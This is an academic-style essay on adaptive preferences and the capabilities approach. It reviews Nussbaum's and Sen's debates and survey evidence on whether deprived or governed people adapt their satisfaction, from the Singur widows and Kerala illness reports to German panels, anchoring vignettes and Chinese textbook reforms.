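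Nussbaum's account of how her list of capabilities changed is evidence that other people influenced it and that she decided whose views to adopt. She had once treated property rights as only a means to other ends, partly because she associated them with American libertarians who opposed redistribution. She gave property a prominent place after women in India told her how much they wanted land in their own names. She added the relationship with animals and nature because Scandinavian participants insisted on it, although some South Asian participants thought it a romantic indulgence when people were suffering. She kept this item while admitting that there is no consensus on it and that her confidence in it should be lower.

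Capability theorists hope for a consensus on a list of opportunities that everyone is owed, but they want that consensus to include only reliable preferences. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon also objects that people whose preferences are classed as unreliable may therefore lose their say in the list, though they often have the most to gain from it.

Uma Narayan objects to how outsiders read particular lives. In *Minds of Their Own* (2002) she discusses the Pirzada women, members of a Sufi community in Delhi who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They disliked the discomfort of the veil and the limits on their schooling and movement, but they valued the respectability and economic support they gained. Narayan describes them as "bargaining with patriarchy", a phrase she takes from the sociologist Deniz Kandiyoti. Custom offered these benefits and burdens together, and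 the women couldn't accept only the benefits. Narayan thinks outsiders wrongly see such women either as prisoners who hate everything about their lives or as dupes who accept everything they were taught. She would treat a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person is seriously impaired or literally coerced.

Khader can accept most of this, since she also warns against mistaking a forced trade-off for a deformed preference. Nussbaum can reply that women's skill in bargaining doesn't justify the terms they face, just as Vasanti's decision to stay with her husband didn't justify his conduct. The women Narayan describes knew the disadvantages of the arrangement, and an investigator could ask which parts they would drop if they could. If a government's laws tie respectability to seclusion, for example by refusing pensions to widows who don't live with male relatives, the government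 is partly responsible for the arrangement, however sensibly women choose within it.

The more general charge is that anyone who uses such a list will override people's choices for their own good. Nussbaum's main safeguard is that people must be able to do the things on the list, but they are free not to do them. She notes that the American Amish believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics, but can still support everyone's right to vote. In Pakistan, a traditional Muslim woman named Hamida Khala regretted giving up the veil, yet vehemently opposed a campaign to make all women wear it. Nussbaum also separates justifying the list from enforcing it. She offers it as a basis for persuasion, and would allow military or economic sanctions only in response to grave crimes against humanity.

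These safeguards answer the cruder forms of the charge, but Robeyns points out that they create a difficulty. A person may have a capability and not use it because she believes it isn't meant for her. If observers treat this as her free choice, they will miss the adaptation they were looking for. A government that has opened its universities to women can then point to empty places as proof that women prefer to stay at home. Khader would let outsiders talk with such women about their reasons, but she concedes that some people may still reject flourishing afterwards, and that these are hard cases for her view.

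### Sen's preference for public discussion

Sen shares Nussbaum's distrust of satisfaction but has refused to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) he accepts listing important capabilities for a particular purpose, but objects to theorists settling one list for good without public discussion. He also argues that which capabilities are important changes over time. He thinks it was reasonable, when India became independent in 1947, to concentrate on basic health and elementary schooling without worrying much about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but that the internet later made such communication important too.

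Nussbaum replies that Sen can't avoid choosing which freedoms are central and which are bad. He often writes as if freedom in general were the goal, but freedoms conflict. Rich donors' freedom to fund political campaigns reduces the value of other people's votes, and landlords' freedom to keep their estates hinders land reform. Many societies have regarded a husband's power to have sex with his wife without her consent as part of his liberty.

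Sen could agree and say that the public should choose what goes on the list. But Robeyns explains that a group brought up to expect little may leave off things it has learned to think unattainable, so adaptation could return through the discussion meant to correct it. Discussion does expose people to others who expect more, though, and a list imposed from outside can't be corrected in this way. Sen and Nussbaum also disagree less than they seem to. Nussbaum keeps her items abstract so that citizens, legislatures and courts can work out the details, and Sen clearly thinks that health and education belong on any sensible list. They differ most over who should have the final say when the public leaves something out.

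### What a flourishing test can show about a ruler

Investigators can use even a modest list of what people need to flourish to find deprivation that contented people don't report. Suppose that 90 per cent of mothers in a province say they are satisfied with their children's growth, but nurses measure the children and find that 35 per cent are stunted. Stunted children are much too short for their age, usually because of long-term poor nutrition. The mothers may be comparing their children with the neighbours' children, who are just as short. The governor can't cite the mothers' satisfaction as evidence that the children are well fed.

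The measurements don't show that the governor is to blame. If only 15 per cent of children are stunted in a neighbouring province with similar incomes and harvests, that is some evidence that he could have done better.

A flourishing test is much less help with a ruler who meets people's material needs but takes away their say in decisions. The United Nations Development Programme compiles a Human Development Index from life expectancy, schooling and income. The index places the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that allows no political parties, in its highest category. It is accurate about what it covers, but it doesn't cover political participation. An investigator who used it as a complete standard of flourishing would therefore find nothing missing from people's lives there, and neither would the many residents who are satisfied with their lives.

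The political half of Nussbaum's tenth capability requires that people be able to take part effectively in the choices that govern their lives, with protection for free speech and association. A steward who houses, feeds and educates everyone but has abolished elections fails this requirement, and Nussbaum doesn't allow excellence in other areas to make up for it. Participation must also be effective. Nussbaum observes that women in many countries have a nominal right to take part in politics but face violence if they leave home. Similarly, a steward might invite comments on every plan and never change one. An investigator could check for this by looking for decisions that the public changed against the steward's wishes.

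All of this depends on political control belonging on the list, and the steward's defenders will say that his subjects don't miss it. Nussbaum answers that people who have acquired the central capabilities don't want to go back. Her evidence is strongest for literacy, health and safety from violence. For politics, she relies partly on the claim that regimes that thwart the central capabilities are unstable, and gives Iran as an example. But the Islamic Republic was 21 years old when her book appeared in 2000, and it ruled for at least another quarter century. Its survival weakens her argument, though it doesn't show that Iranians are content to go without a say, because a regime can last through fear.

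Sen's case for political freedom in *Development as Freedom* (1999) applies even to people who don't yet miss it. He thinks political freedom is valuable in itself, but also that it gives rulers a reason to pay attention to people's needs and lets people work out what those needs are, partly by arguing with one another. The steward's subjects have lost the last two benefits. They can't remove him if he becomes careless or cruel, and until then they have fewer chances to discover what they would object to.

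### When the ruler is the one being judged

A ruler who writes the list will probably fill it with things he already supplies. He can also accept somebody else's list and set the thresholds low, for example by defining adequate nourishment as 1,600 calories a day for a labourer. Nussbaum's plan to leave such details to legislatures and courts works only where the ruler doesn't control those institutions.

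Outsiders are not necessarily better judges of how people should live. Colonial governments also claimed to know what a good life was and to be bringing it to people who had not asked for it. But colonised people have also used the idea of adaptation against their rulers. Writing from a British prison, Jawaharlal Nehru, later India's first prime minister, compared his compatriots to servants in an English country house who had come to accept their place as natural and hoped at most for promotion. Nussbaum cites him to show that diagnosing adapted wants doesn't have to be an insult from abroad, since the people concerned can make the diagnosis themselves.

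She also says that agreement on a list deserves trust only if the people agreeing have equal respect, freedom from intimidation, a chance to learn about the world, and security against desperate want. A ruler can deny his subjects all of these. Investigators therefore need contributors he can't punish, such as emigrants and people who live under other governments, alongside residents who can speak anonymously. They should also fix the items and thresholds before collecting data, so that neither the ruler nor his critics can adjust the standard to suit the results.

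Evaluators could avoid the question of who has the authority to set the standard for much of the list by starting from what the ruler has already promised. Most governments claim to want their people to be healthy, literate and safe, and many have signed treaties to that effect. A government has little basis for objecting that foreigners are imposing their values when they measure infant deaths against its own target.

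Political control is the item a ruler has most reason to leave off a list of what people need to flourish, and his subjects might agree to leave it off. After open debate, they might decide that they care more about good administration than about taking part in it. Their decision would deserve weight, but they could hold that debate only if they were already free to criticise the ruler and organise against him, and those freedoms are most of what political control requires.

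## Survey evidence on whether people adapt to deprivation

The philosophers in this dispute argue largely from individual lives, such as Jayamma's and Vasanti's, which can't show how common adapted contentment is. Economists and health researchers have surveyed large samples, but they use "adaptation" more broadly, for any case where people's satisfaction returns towards its earlier level after their circumstances change. Someone whose satisfaction recovers after a misfortune may have lowered her standards, but she may also have made friends, learned new skills or found the misfortune less bad than she had feared.

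### Widows and widowers in Singur

Begon's example of the widows and widowers comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in 1944 in Singur, near Calcutta. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, and Sen later made them famous. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows called their health ill or indifferent. Sen also reported that 45.6 per cent of widowers and no widows called it "indifferent". (Nussbaum gives 45.6 per cent for the two answers together, but Sen gives it for "indifferent" alone.) So about 2.9 per cent of widowers called themselves ill, hardly more than the 2.5 per cent of widows. Nearly the whole gap therefore comes from the answer "indifferent", which is vaguer and depends more on how much health people think they should expect.

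That result would follow if widows had learned to expect very little, but there are other possible explanations. Many widows in Bengal at the time had married much older men as girls, and they rarely remarried, while widowers often did. The men who were still widowers may therefore have been older and frailer than the widows. Interviewers in Indian health surveys also often let one member of a household answer for the others. If they did so in Singur, some of the answers about widows' health may have come from their sons.

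A widow may also have understood the question differently. Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) discusses the claim that a typical Indian village woman, asked about her own welfare, would either not understand the question or answer about her family's welfare instead. Sen doesn't conclude that she has no welfare of her own, partly because political organising can quickly change how women see their interests.

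Age and proxy answers could explain part of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain why no widows reported "indifferent" health. The evidence Nussbaum gives that these widows were in worse health is that Indian widows generally are. The survey gives good reason to suspect that deprived people under-report illness, but it is a poor basis for estimating by how much.

### Reported illness in Kerala, Bihar and the United States

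Sen (2002), in *Health*, an editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, compared how much illness people report with how long they live. The Indian state of Kerala had nearly universal literacy among the young and the country's highest life expectancy, about 74 years, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness of any state. Bihar had poor schools and medical services, low life expectancy and some of the lowest rates of reported illness. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans, disease by disease. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Bihar was the healthiest of the three places and the United States the least healthy.

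Sen's explanation is that people with little schooling and little access to doctors see treatable conditions as a normal part of life. He makes an exception for pain and other sensations, since a doctor can't sensibly tell someone who feels no pain that she is in pain.

The charts printed with the editorial compare illness reports from India in the mid-1970s and the United States in the mid-1980s with life expectancy in the mid-1990s. The gap in dates probably matters little for the Indian states, because *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap 2017), which reviewed national surveys from 1953–54 to 2014, found that reported illness stayed well above the national average in Kerala and well below it in Bihar. But the surveys did not always define illness the same way. The early ones counted people as ill if, for example, they had stayed in bed for a day or could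 not carry on their normal activities. Later ones counted anyone who felt unwell, which leaves more room for differences in what people consider normal.

Keralans may also have had more illness to report. A diabetic who gets good treatment might live with the disease for thirty years, while a similar man without treatment dies after ten. The treated man has twenty more years in which he can tell a surveyor that he is ill. The healthier state can therefore have a higher rate of reported illness even when people answer accurately.

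Diagnosis has a similar effect. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so people can't report it until someone measures it. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* compared people's own reports with diagnostic tests and found that the reports understated both high blood pressure and lung disease. A man who doesn't know that his blood pressure is high hasn't lowered his standards, and a nurse could change his answer by measuring it. Sen's own explanation is also mainly about what people know. The Kerala comparison is therefore better evidence that deprivation keeps people ignorant of their illnesses than that it teaches them to be content with being ill.

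Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found that Indians with no education reported more illness than the most educated on all four measures in national surveys from 1995 to 2004. One might expect the opposite if ignorance made disadvantaged people report less illness. The uneducated had 1.49 times the odds of reporting any illness, so if 20 per cent of the most educated reported one, about 27 per cent of the uneducated would. Srinivasan and colleagues reached a similar result with data from 2014.

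This weakens the claim that disadvantage generally prevents people from noticing that they are ill, but it doesn't refute Sen's comparison between states. Suppose that 30 per cent of uneducated people and 20 per cent of educated people report an illness in a state with good clinics, while 12 and 8 per cent do in a state with bad clinics. The reports would correctly identify the sicker group within each state, but they could still mislead anyone who used them to compare the states' health services, because far more people report illness in the state with good clinics.

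Researchers who measure advantage by money often find the reverse pattern. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* starts from the fact that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness although poorer ones die sooner. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite Dilip (2002), who found that Keralans in the highest-spending households were 41 per cent more likely to report an illness than those in the lowest-spending ones. Dilip thought unequal access to care might explain part of such gaps, and illness may also raise a household's spending through medical bills.

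Answers also depend on where people draw the line between "good" and "fair" health, which can vary from place to place. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* reports that region affects where older women draw it. Researchers can estimate these differences by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary patients, a method called anchoring vignettes.

### Following the same people over time

A survey that questions each person once can make people appear to adapt to poverty when they have not, because it compares different people. Suppose people who have been poor for one year rate their lives at 5.5 out of 10 on average, and those who have been poor for six years at 6.5. This gap could arise without anyone adapting if the people who minded poverty most worked hardest to escape it, leaving mainly cheerful people in the six-year group.

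Panel studies avoid this problem by interviewing the same people year after year. A simple model of their answers is:

satisfaction of person *i* in year *t* = *α*ᵢ + *β*ₖ + effects of other circumstances + error

Here *α*ᵢ is the person's usual level of satisfaction, and *β*ₖ is the average effect of being in the *k*th year of poverty. If *β* is −1 in the first year and 0 in the sixth, people have adapted fully. If it is still −1 in the sixth, they haven't adapted at all. Economists call this a fixed-effects model. Because it includes each person's own usual level, a naturally cheerful person doesn't look like one who has adapted.

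In *One man's rags are another man's riches* (2004), Burchardt used ten years of the British Household Panel Survey to test whether people judge their finances by what they used to have. She compared people with the same current income but different histories. For example, three people might each earn £20,000 now, but Anna used to earn £10,000, Ben has always earned £20,000, and Carol used to earn £30,000. If people never adjusted, Anna should be the most satisfied with her finances and Carol the least. If they adjusted completely, all three should be equally satisfied.

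Over the longer periods Burchardt studied, which ran to nine years, people whose income had risen were no more satisfied than people whose income had stayed steady, and people whose income had fallen were less satisfied. She concluded that people adapt to rising incomes but less so to falling ones. From one year to the next, oddly, even people whose income had just risen were less satisfied than people with a steady income. Burchardt did not take this as firm evidence of short-term adaptation.

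Ben and Carol now have the same income, but Carol remembers having a higher one. A government that has kept people's incomes low for as long as they can remember may therefore hear fewer complaints than one that recently cut their incomes to the same level.

Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, fell further the poorer they were, and did not recover while they stayed poor. None of the causes of poverty they examined explained this lack of adaptation. This is strong evidence against the idea that people soon get used to poverty, at least in a rich country, where poor families can compare themselves with better-off neighbours more easily than in a village where everyone is poor.

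### Unemployment, bereavement and disability

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Andrew Clark, Ed Diener and colleagues, 2008) used twenty years of German panel data to study people's satisfaction before and after several life events. It included the years before each event because people often become unhappy in advance. If a marriage is already miserable the year before a divorce, comparing later years with that year makes the recovery look more complete than it is.

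"Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction" (Clark et al., 2008) found little sign that men adapt to unemployment. It could not reject the hypothesis that people adapt completely to marriage, divorce, the death of a spouse, the birth of a child and layoffs. This is weaker than showing that everyone recovers, since a small lasting effect can be hard to detect. The different results for layoffs and unemployment suggest that people recover from losing a job once they have new work, but not from months without any.

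The German widows' recovery doesn't explain the Singur widows' answers. The German widows adapted to a husband's death, and most had a pension and medical care. The Singur widows also lived with the poverty and low status that followed.

Events also come in clusters. A widow may lose her husband, her home and much of her income in the same year, and if a model includes only the death, its estimate of the death's effect will include the effects of the other losses. Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2024), in *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, compared several ways of analysing such events jointly in German panel data. They pointed out that adjusting for everything that happens after an event is also a mistake, because some of it, such as a widow's move to a smaller home, may be part of the event's effect.

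Researchers disagree most about disability. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, used British panel data for what they called illustrative calculations. They estimated that people who became disabled recovered roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the satisfaction they had lost, with less recovery when the disability was severe. At that rate, someone who dropped from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale would end up at about 5.6 to 6. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons for several years before and after they became disabled. He found moderate to large drops in satisfaction and little recovery.

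Both studies found that, on average, newly disabled people's satisfaction fell and did not fully recover. Some people's satisfaction did recover, but neither study can show why. A man who learns to use a wheelchair and moves to a house without stairs has a better life than he had in the first month, and his rising satisfaction accurately reflects that. The studies also provide little evidence about people who were born disabled, including some of those whose testimony Barnes defends.

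### Why panels miss adaptation that began in childhood

The model used to analyze panels cannot detect the kind of adaptation that worried Sen and Nussbaum. If a woman has been poor since birth, researchers have no answers from before her poverty to compare with her later ones. If her upbringing taught her to expect little, the effect is part of *α*ᵢ, her usual level of satisfaction, and the model cannot distinguish it from a cheerful temperament.

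Suppose that two women both rate their life satisfaction at 7 every year for twenty years. One is rich and would score 7 however she had grown up. The other is poor and would score 4 if she hadn't learned as a child to expect so little. Their scores don't reveal this difference, and because neither woman's circumstances change, researchers can't use her scores to learn how poverty affects satisfaction. The German and British panels interview mainly adults, so most respondents' formative years are over before their first interview.

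When everyone in a country has lived under the same government throughout a panel study, researchers have no other government to compare it with. People can also change what they mean by a number on the scale, as Fabian and colleagues found in their interviews, and researchers can't distinguish this from a change in how people feel if the panel records only the numbers. The most unhappy people may stop answering the survey or die early, which makes the remaining group appear to have recovered.

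### Asking people in poor communities

Robert Biswas-Diener and Ed Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slums, slept on the pavement or did sex work. On a three-point scale where 2 was neutral, their average satisfaction with life as a whole was 1.93, slightly below neutral. Their average across particular parts of life, such as family and friends, was 2.3. They were more satisfied than one might expect, but the sample was small, and people who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse.

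David Clark, in *Visions of Development* (2002), asked poor South Africans in a village and a township what makes a good life. He later studied what poor South Africans think people need, first with Qizilbash and then with the economist Abigail Barr. Housing, food, water and work were among the things people named most often, and in Clark's fieldwork they endorsed most, though not all, of the capabilities on philosophers' lists. Poverty had evidently not stopped these people from knowing what they lacked. But someone can say that people need decent housing even if she has stopped hoping for it herself, so these answers are better evidence about her values than about whether her satisfaction has adapted.

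Comparisons between countries also count against the idea that poor people are generally content. Angus Deaton (2008), in *Income, Health, and Well-Being around the World*, analysed a 2006 Gallup poll of adults in 132 countries. People in poor countries rated their lives much lower, and each doubling of average national income went with a rise of nearly one point in life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. But as many Kenyans as Britons were satisfied with their health, and more Kenyans than Americans were, although Kenyans died much younger. Neither life satisfaction nor satisfaction with health closely tracked life expectancy or the spread of HIV. Deaton's comparison covers a different question from the Indian surveys and uses the same questionnaire everywhere, so it usefully supports Sen's view that self-reports are a poor guide to a population's health.

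Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga (2018), in *The Half-Life of Happiness*, studied very poor families in Latin America, some of whom had received better housing from a charity. The charity provided the houses in random order, so the families still waiting served as a comparison group. Satisfaction rose substantially among those with new houses, but about 60 per cent of the gain had disappeared after roughly another eight months, even though the houses were as solid as before. The later survey alone would therefore have missed more than half of the initial gain in satisfaction.

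### Which conditions people adapt to

| Change or condition | Evidence | How far people adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Rising income | British panel (Burchardt) | Fully, or nearly so, in satisfaction with their finances |
| Divorce, death of a spouse, being laid off | German panel (Clark, Diener and colleagues) | Possibly fully, on average |
| Better housing for very poor families | Latin American experiment (Galiani and colleagues) | Partly, losing about 60 per cent of the gain |
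| Becoming disabled | British and German panels (Oswald and Powdthavee; Lucas) | Partly or very little; estimates differ |
| Falling income | British panel (Burchardt) | Less than to rising income |
| Unemployment | German panel (Clark, Diener and colleagues) | Hardly at all among men |
| Becoming poor as an adult | German panel (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi) | Hardly at all |
| Deprivation since childhood | One-off surveys, such as those in Singur and Calcutta | Unknown |

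Most of these results come from two rich countries in recent decades, so they may not hold for people in other places or times. Within those limits, they suggest that how far to trust a population's reports of satisfaction depends on what has happened to it.

If a government cuts pensions by a quarter and most pensioners still call themselves satisfied two years later, its critics can't easily dismiss this as adaptation, because the panel surveys suggest that people continue to mind a loss of income. The critics would do better to ask whether the pensioners' children have made up the difference, or whether the pensioners are afraid to complain. If neither is true, their satisfaction is fairly good evidence that the cut has hurt them less than expected.

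By contrast, if a government doubled incomes over ten years and people were about as satisfied with their finances as before, its opponents couldn't cite this as proof that the growth had done no good.

A population that has always been deprived is the hardest to judge. The evidence on poverty can't be applied to it, because the people who failed to adapt in the German panel had known something better. If a government closed all the secondary schools in a province, parents who had expected their children to attend would probably complain for years. The children might complain much less at forty. A panel that began interviewing them at eighteen would record steady answers and no adaptation, because none of them would have been to secondary school.

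## Evidence that governments change what people approve of

To find out whether a ruler's power makes people approve of the ruler, researchers compare people who came under different rulers, schoolbooks or censors for reasons other than their own opinions. Armies divided Germany in 1945, Chinese provinces changed their textbooks in different years, and two economists chose at random which students in Beijing would get past the censors. Williams's principle discounts acceptance that a ruler's coercive power produced, so applying it to people's acceptance of a ruler requires knowing whether that power produced it.

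A government can become more popular without governing better by changing people's wants, standards or information, or by frightening them into praising it.

### Different standards behind the same answer

In 2002 interviewers asked people in two provinces of China and three of Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The 430 Chinese respondents claimed more say than the 551 Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for seven decades, which Chinese voters had no power to do. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used this result in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* to demonstrate anchoring vignettes, the method mentioned earlier for correcting differences in how people use the same words.

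A vignette is a few sentences about an invented person. In this survey all the invented people lacked clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours back an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win. Jane has heard the same promise from an opposition party, but the government is certain to win. Moses can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence. The method then works like this:

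1. The interviewer asks the respondent how much say he has himself.
2. She asks the same question, with the same five possible answers, about each of the invented people.
3. The researcher notes where the respondent's answer about himself falls among his answers about the others. With three vignettes there are seven possible places, from below Moses to above Alison.
4. The researcher compares respondents by these places and not by the words they chose.

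Two made-up respondents show the effect:

| | Luis | Mei |
|---|---|---|
| Own say | Little (2) | Some (3) |
| Moses's say | None (1) | Some (3) |
| Jane's say | Some (3) | A lot (4) |
| Alison's say | Unlimited (5) | Unlimited (5) |
| Place among the vignettes | Between Moses and Jane | Level with Moses |

Mei claims more say in government than Luis does, but she also thinks that Moses, a man who can't vote and whom the government ignores, has some say. Luis thinks he has more say than Moses, but Mei doesn't think she does. Because both are judging the same situation, the difference between their answers about Moses measures the difference between their standards.

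The correction reversed the ranking of the two countries in the real data. Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses. King and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for age, sex and education. In it, the Chinese appeared to have about 0.67 standard deviations more influence than the Mexicans before the correction, and 0.36 less after it. The Chinese respondents needed far less influence than the Mexicans to call it "little" rather than "none".

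The method relies on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the invented people. A woman who demands more of her own life than of theirs before she calls it good would violate it. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the stories in the same way. King and colleagues considered using a person who could run 20 kilometres as an example of good health, but some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who ran that far must be peculiar or even mentally ill.

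They also checked the method against a physical measurement, using surveys of 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia. Half of the respondents took an eye test. The Chinese had clearly worse sight. On average they saw at 6 metres what a person with normal sight sees at about 10.8 metres, compared with 8 metres for the Slovaks. People's own reports showed no difference between the countries, but the reports corrected with vignettes showed that the Chinese saw worse. In *Slipping Anchor?* (2011), Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues later tested both assumptions among older people in England who had rated their memory and mobility. They rejected both, although a weaker test supported response consistency for memory. So vignettes can bring answers closer to the truth without making them accurate.

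Vignettes only partly correct for insincerity. If a frightened respondent exaggerates his own influence and Moses's equally, the exaggeration cancels out. If he exaggerates only his own to flatter the government, the corrected figure is still too high, and the true gap between China and Mexico is wider than the study suggests. But the 40 per cent who placed themselves below Moses showed little sign of flattering the government.

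The study is good evidence that standards differed, but not that the Chinese government lowered them. China and Mexico differ in many ways, and the Mexicans' standards may have risen when they saw an election remove a government. To find out whether governments change people's standards, researchers would have to put the same vignettes to the same people before and after a political change. This wouldn't cost much, since only some respondents need to judge the vignettes. In the six-country health surveys reported in *Comparability of self rated health* (Salomon, Tandon and Murray 2004), 3,012 people rated their own health and only 406 rated the vignettes.

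### What East Germans wanted after communism

Germany comes closer to an experiment, because the border between its two halves followed from the positions of the occupying armies and bargaining among the Allies, not from what Germans wanted. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared people from the two halves in 1997 and 2002, using about 18,400 interviews from a German household panel. Respondents said whether they wanted the state or private forces to provide financial security for five groups: the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The researchers thought the effect of living under communism could go either way, since forty-five years of an intrusive state might have made East Germans long for free markets.

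In 1997, East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar West Germans to say that responsibility should lie only or mostly with the state. The gap was largest among people who had lived longest under communism. Depending on the question, it was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that self-interest explained about a quarter of the gap between East and West Germans' support for state provision, since the eastern states were poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country. Migration was harder to account for. About 3 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19.1 million. If those who disliked state provision were the likeliest to go, the people left behind would have favoured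 it even if communism had changed nobody's mind. The age pattern doesn't settle this, because older East Germans were also the ones who had had the chance to leave. The better evidence is that East Germans' views moved towards West Germans' between 1997 and 2002, and that roughly two thirds of this movement came from individuals changing their minds rather than from old people dying. If migration had been the only cause of the gap, it should not have shrunk among the same people. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, add that the two halves already differed in some respects before the war, which makes the original size of the effect less certain.

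The gap has not kept shrinking at the speed that led Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln to expect it to close within one or two generations. When interviewers repeated the questions in 2017, 48 per cent of East Germans and 35 per cent of West Germans thought the state should provide for families. Among the 2,327 people who had answered in all three years, the gap had not narrowed significantly since 2002. At that pace, opinions about who should support the sick would take almost another century to converge. Among Germans born in the 1990s, who never lived under communism, those with at least one parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and the old. Whether they were born in the East themselves made no clear difference, so they probably learned these views at home.

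Insincere answers are less of a problem here than in most studies of dictatorships, because the East German state had been gone for seven years by the first interview and nobody needed to please it.

But the study concerns what people want, not whether they approve of their ruler, and East Germans could favour state provision while rejecting the regime that had supplied it. In March 1990, in the country's first free election, the successor to the ruling communist party won about 16 per cent of the vote. Yet in 1997 even people who had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990 favoured state provision more than West Germans did, on four of the five questions. A defender of the old regime could not cite that preference in its favour, since the regime had helped to produce it. But East Germans had seen both systems, and may also have been right about state provision.

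### New textbooks in China

Schools are a more direct means of changing opinion, and the earlier example of Ana, whose state taught her loyalty, assumed that such lessons work. China's government rewrote its secondary-school textbooks with the stated aim of shaping young people's ideology, and provinces introduced the new books in different years between 2004 and 2010. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) used this timing to test whether the books had the intended effect. They surveyed 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied the old books and some the new.

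Comparing the two groups directly would mislead, because students who used the new books were often younger or came from different provinces. The researchers therefore compared changes, a method economists call difference in differences. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of older students from one province trust officials, against 68 per cent of younger students who had the new books. In a province that kept the old books throughout, the figures are 55 and 57 per cent. Trust rose by 8 points in the first province and by 2 in the second, so the method attributes the 6-point difference to the new books. It assumes that trust would have changed by the same amount in both provinces if neither had introduced new books.

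Cantoni and colleagues found that students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, were more sceptical of free markets, and held different views of political participation and democracy in China. The textbooks did not change every view the government had aimed to change, and the evidence that students behaved differently was mixed.

Some students may have learned from the textbook what the authorities wanted to hear and repeated it in the survey without believing it, especially if they had memorised it for an examination. The comparison would not remove this effect. It should cancel out any general caution, because all the students attended the same university and had similar reasons to be careful. The mixed evidence on behaviour fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with sincere new beliefs that made little difference to students' daily lives.

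It is also unclear whether the textbooks changed students' wants, standards or beliefs about the facts. A student who says that China is democratic may have learned about local elections, or may now have a lower standard for calling a country democratic. Asking students to rate descriptions of several imaginary political systems could have distinguished these explanations. The students were also an elite who had done very well in examinations on these books. Pupils who paid less attention may have been influenced less, or they may have been influenced more because they had fewer other sources with which to challenge the books.

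The study will be hard to repeat on later reforms. According to The China Story's *The Changing ‘Dream’ in the Classroom*, a national commission took charge of textbooks in 2017 and planned to replace the regional versions with standard texts by 2020. If all pupils change books at once, researchers will have no pupils still using the old books to compare them with.

### Making peace with what can't be changed

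A ruler may not need to teach people anything if they come to accept whatever they can't escape. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments testing whether people defend a country more when they find it hard to leave. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System Are Likely to Defend the Status Quo*, half of a group of 28 Canadian women read that leaving Canada would become easier, and half that it would become harder. Those who read that it would become harder were less inclined to blame an unfair system for inequality between men and women, which has nothing to do with emigration.

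This is a neat experiment on a tiny sample. With 14 women in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 1.1 standard deviations, and reading one paragraph rarely has an effect that big. Small studies that report an effect also tend to overstate it. The women had no reason to fear the Canadian government, so lying is not a serious worry, though some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. That lack of fear also makes their situation very different from that of people behind a closed border.

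People don't always give in. They often want something more when someone forbids it, a response psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, argued that the outcome depends on whether the restriction is final. Participants read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those told that the new limits would definitely take effect supported them more than a comparison group told nothing about a decision. Those told that officials might still vote the plan down supported it less than the comparison group. The groups' knowledge and experience of the limits were otherwise the same, so the rule's apparent permanence changed their attitude towards it.

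If this holds outside the laboratory, a ruler who wants people to be content has reason to make his decisions look irreversible. Discontent under a ruler who allows appeals may show only that people think complaining could work.

Laurin (2018) tested the idea in the field in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. She surveyed people in the days just before and after an expected change took effect. In San Francisco the change was a ban on the sale of plastic water bottles, in Ontario a ban on smoking in certain places, and across the United States the inauguration of Donald Trump. In all three cases people viewed the change more favourably once it was in force. Everyone had known what was coming, and hardly anyone could have learned much from a few days' experience, so neither new information nor better conditions easily explains the shift. Other explanations are still possible. A newly inaugurated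 president receives respectful ceremonies and news coverage, and people may find it more awkward to criticise him to an interviewer. Laurin also measured people over days, so the results don't show whether this acceptance lasts.

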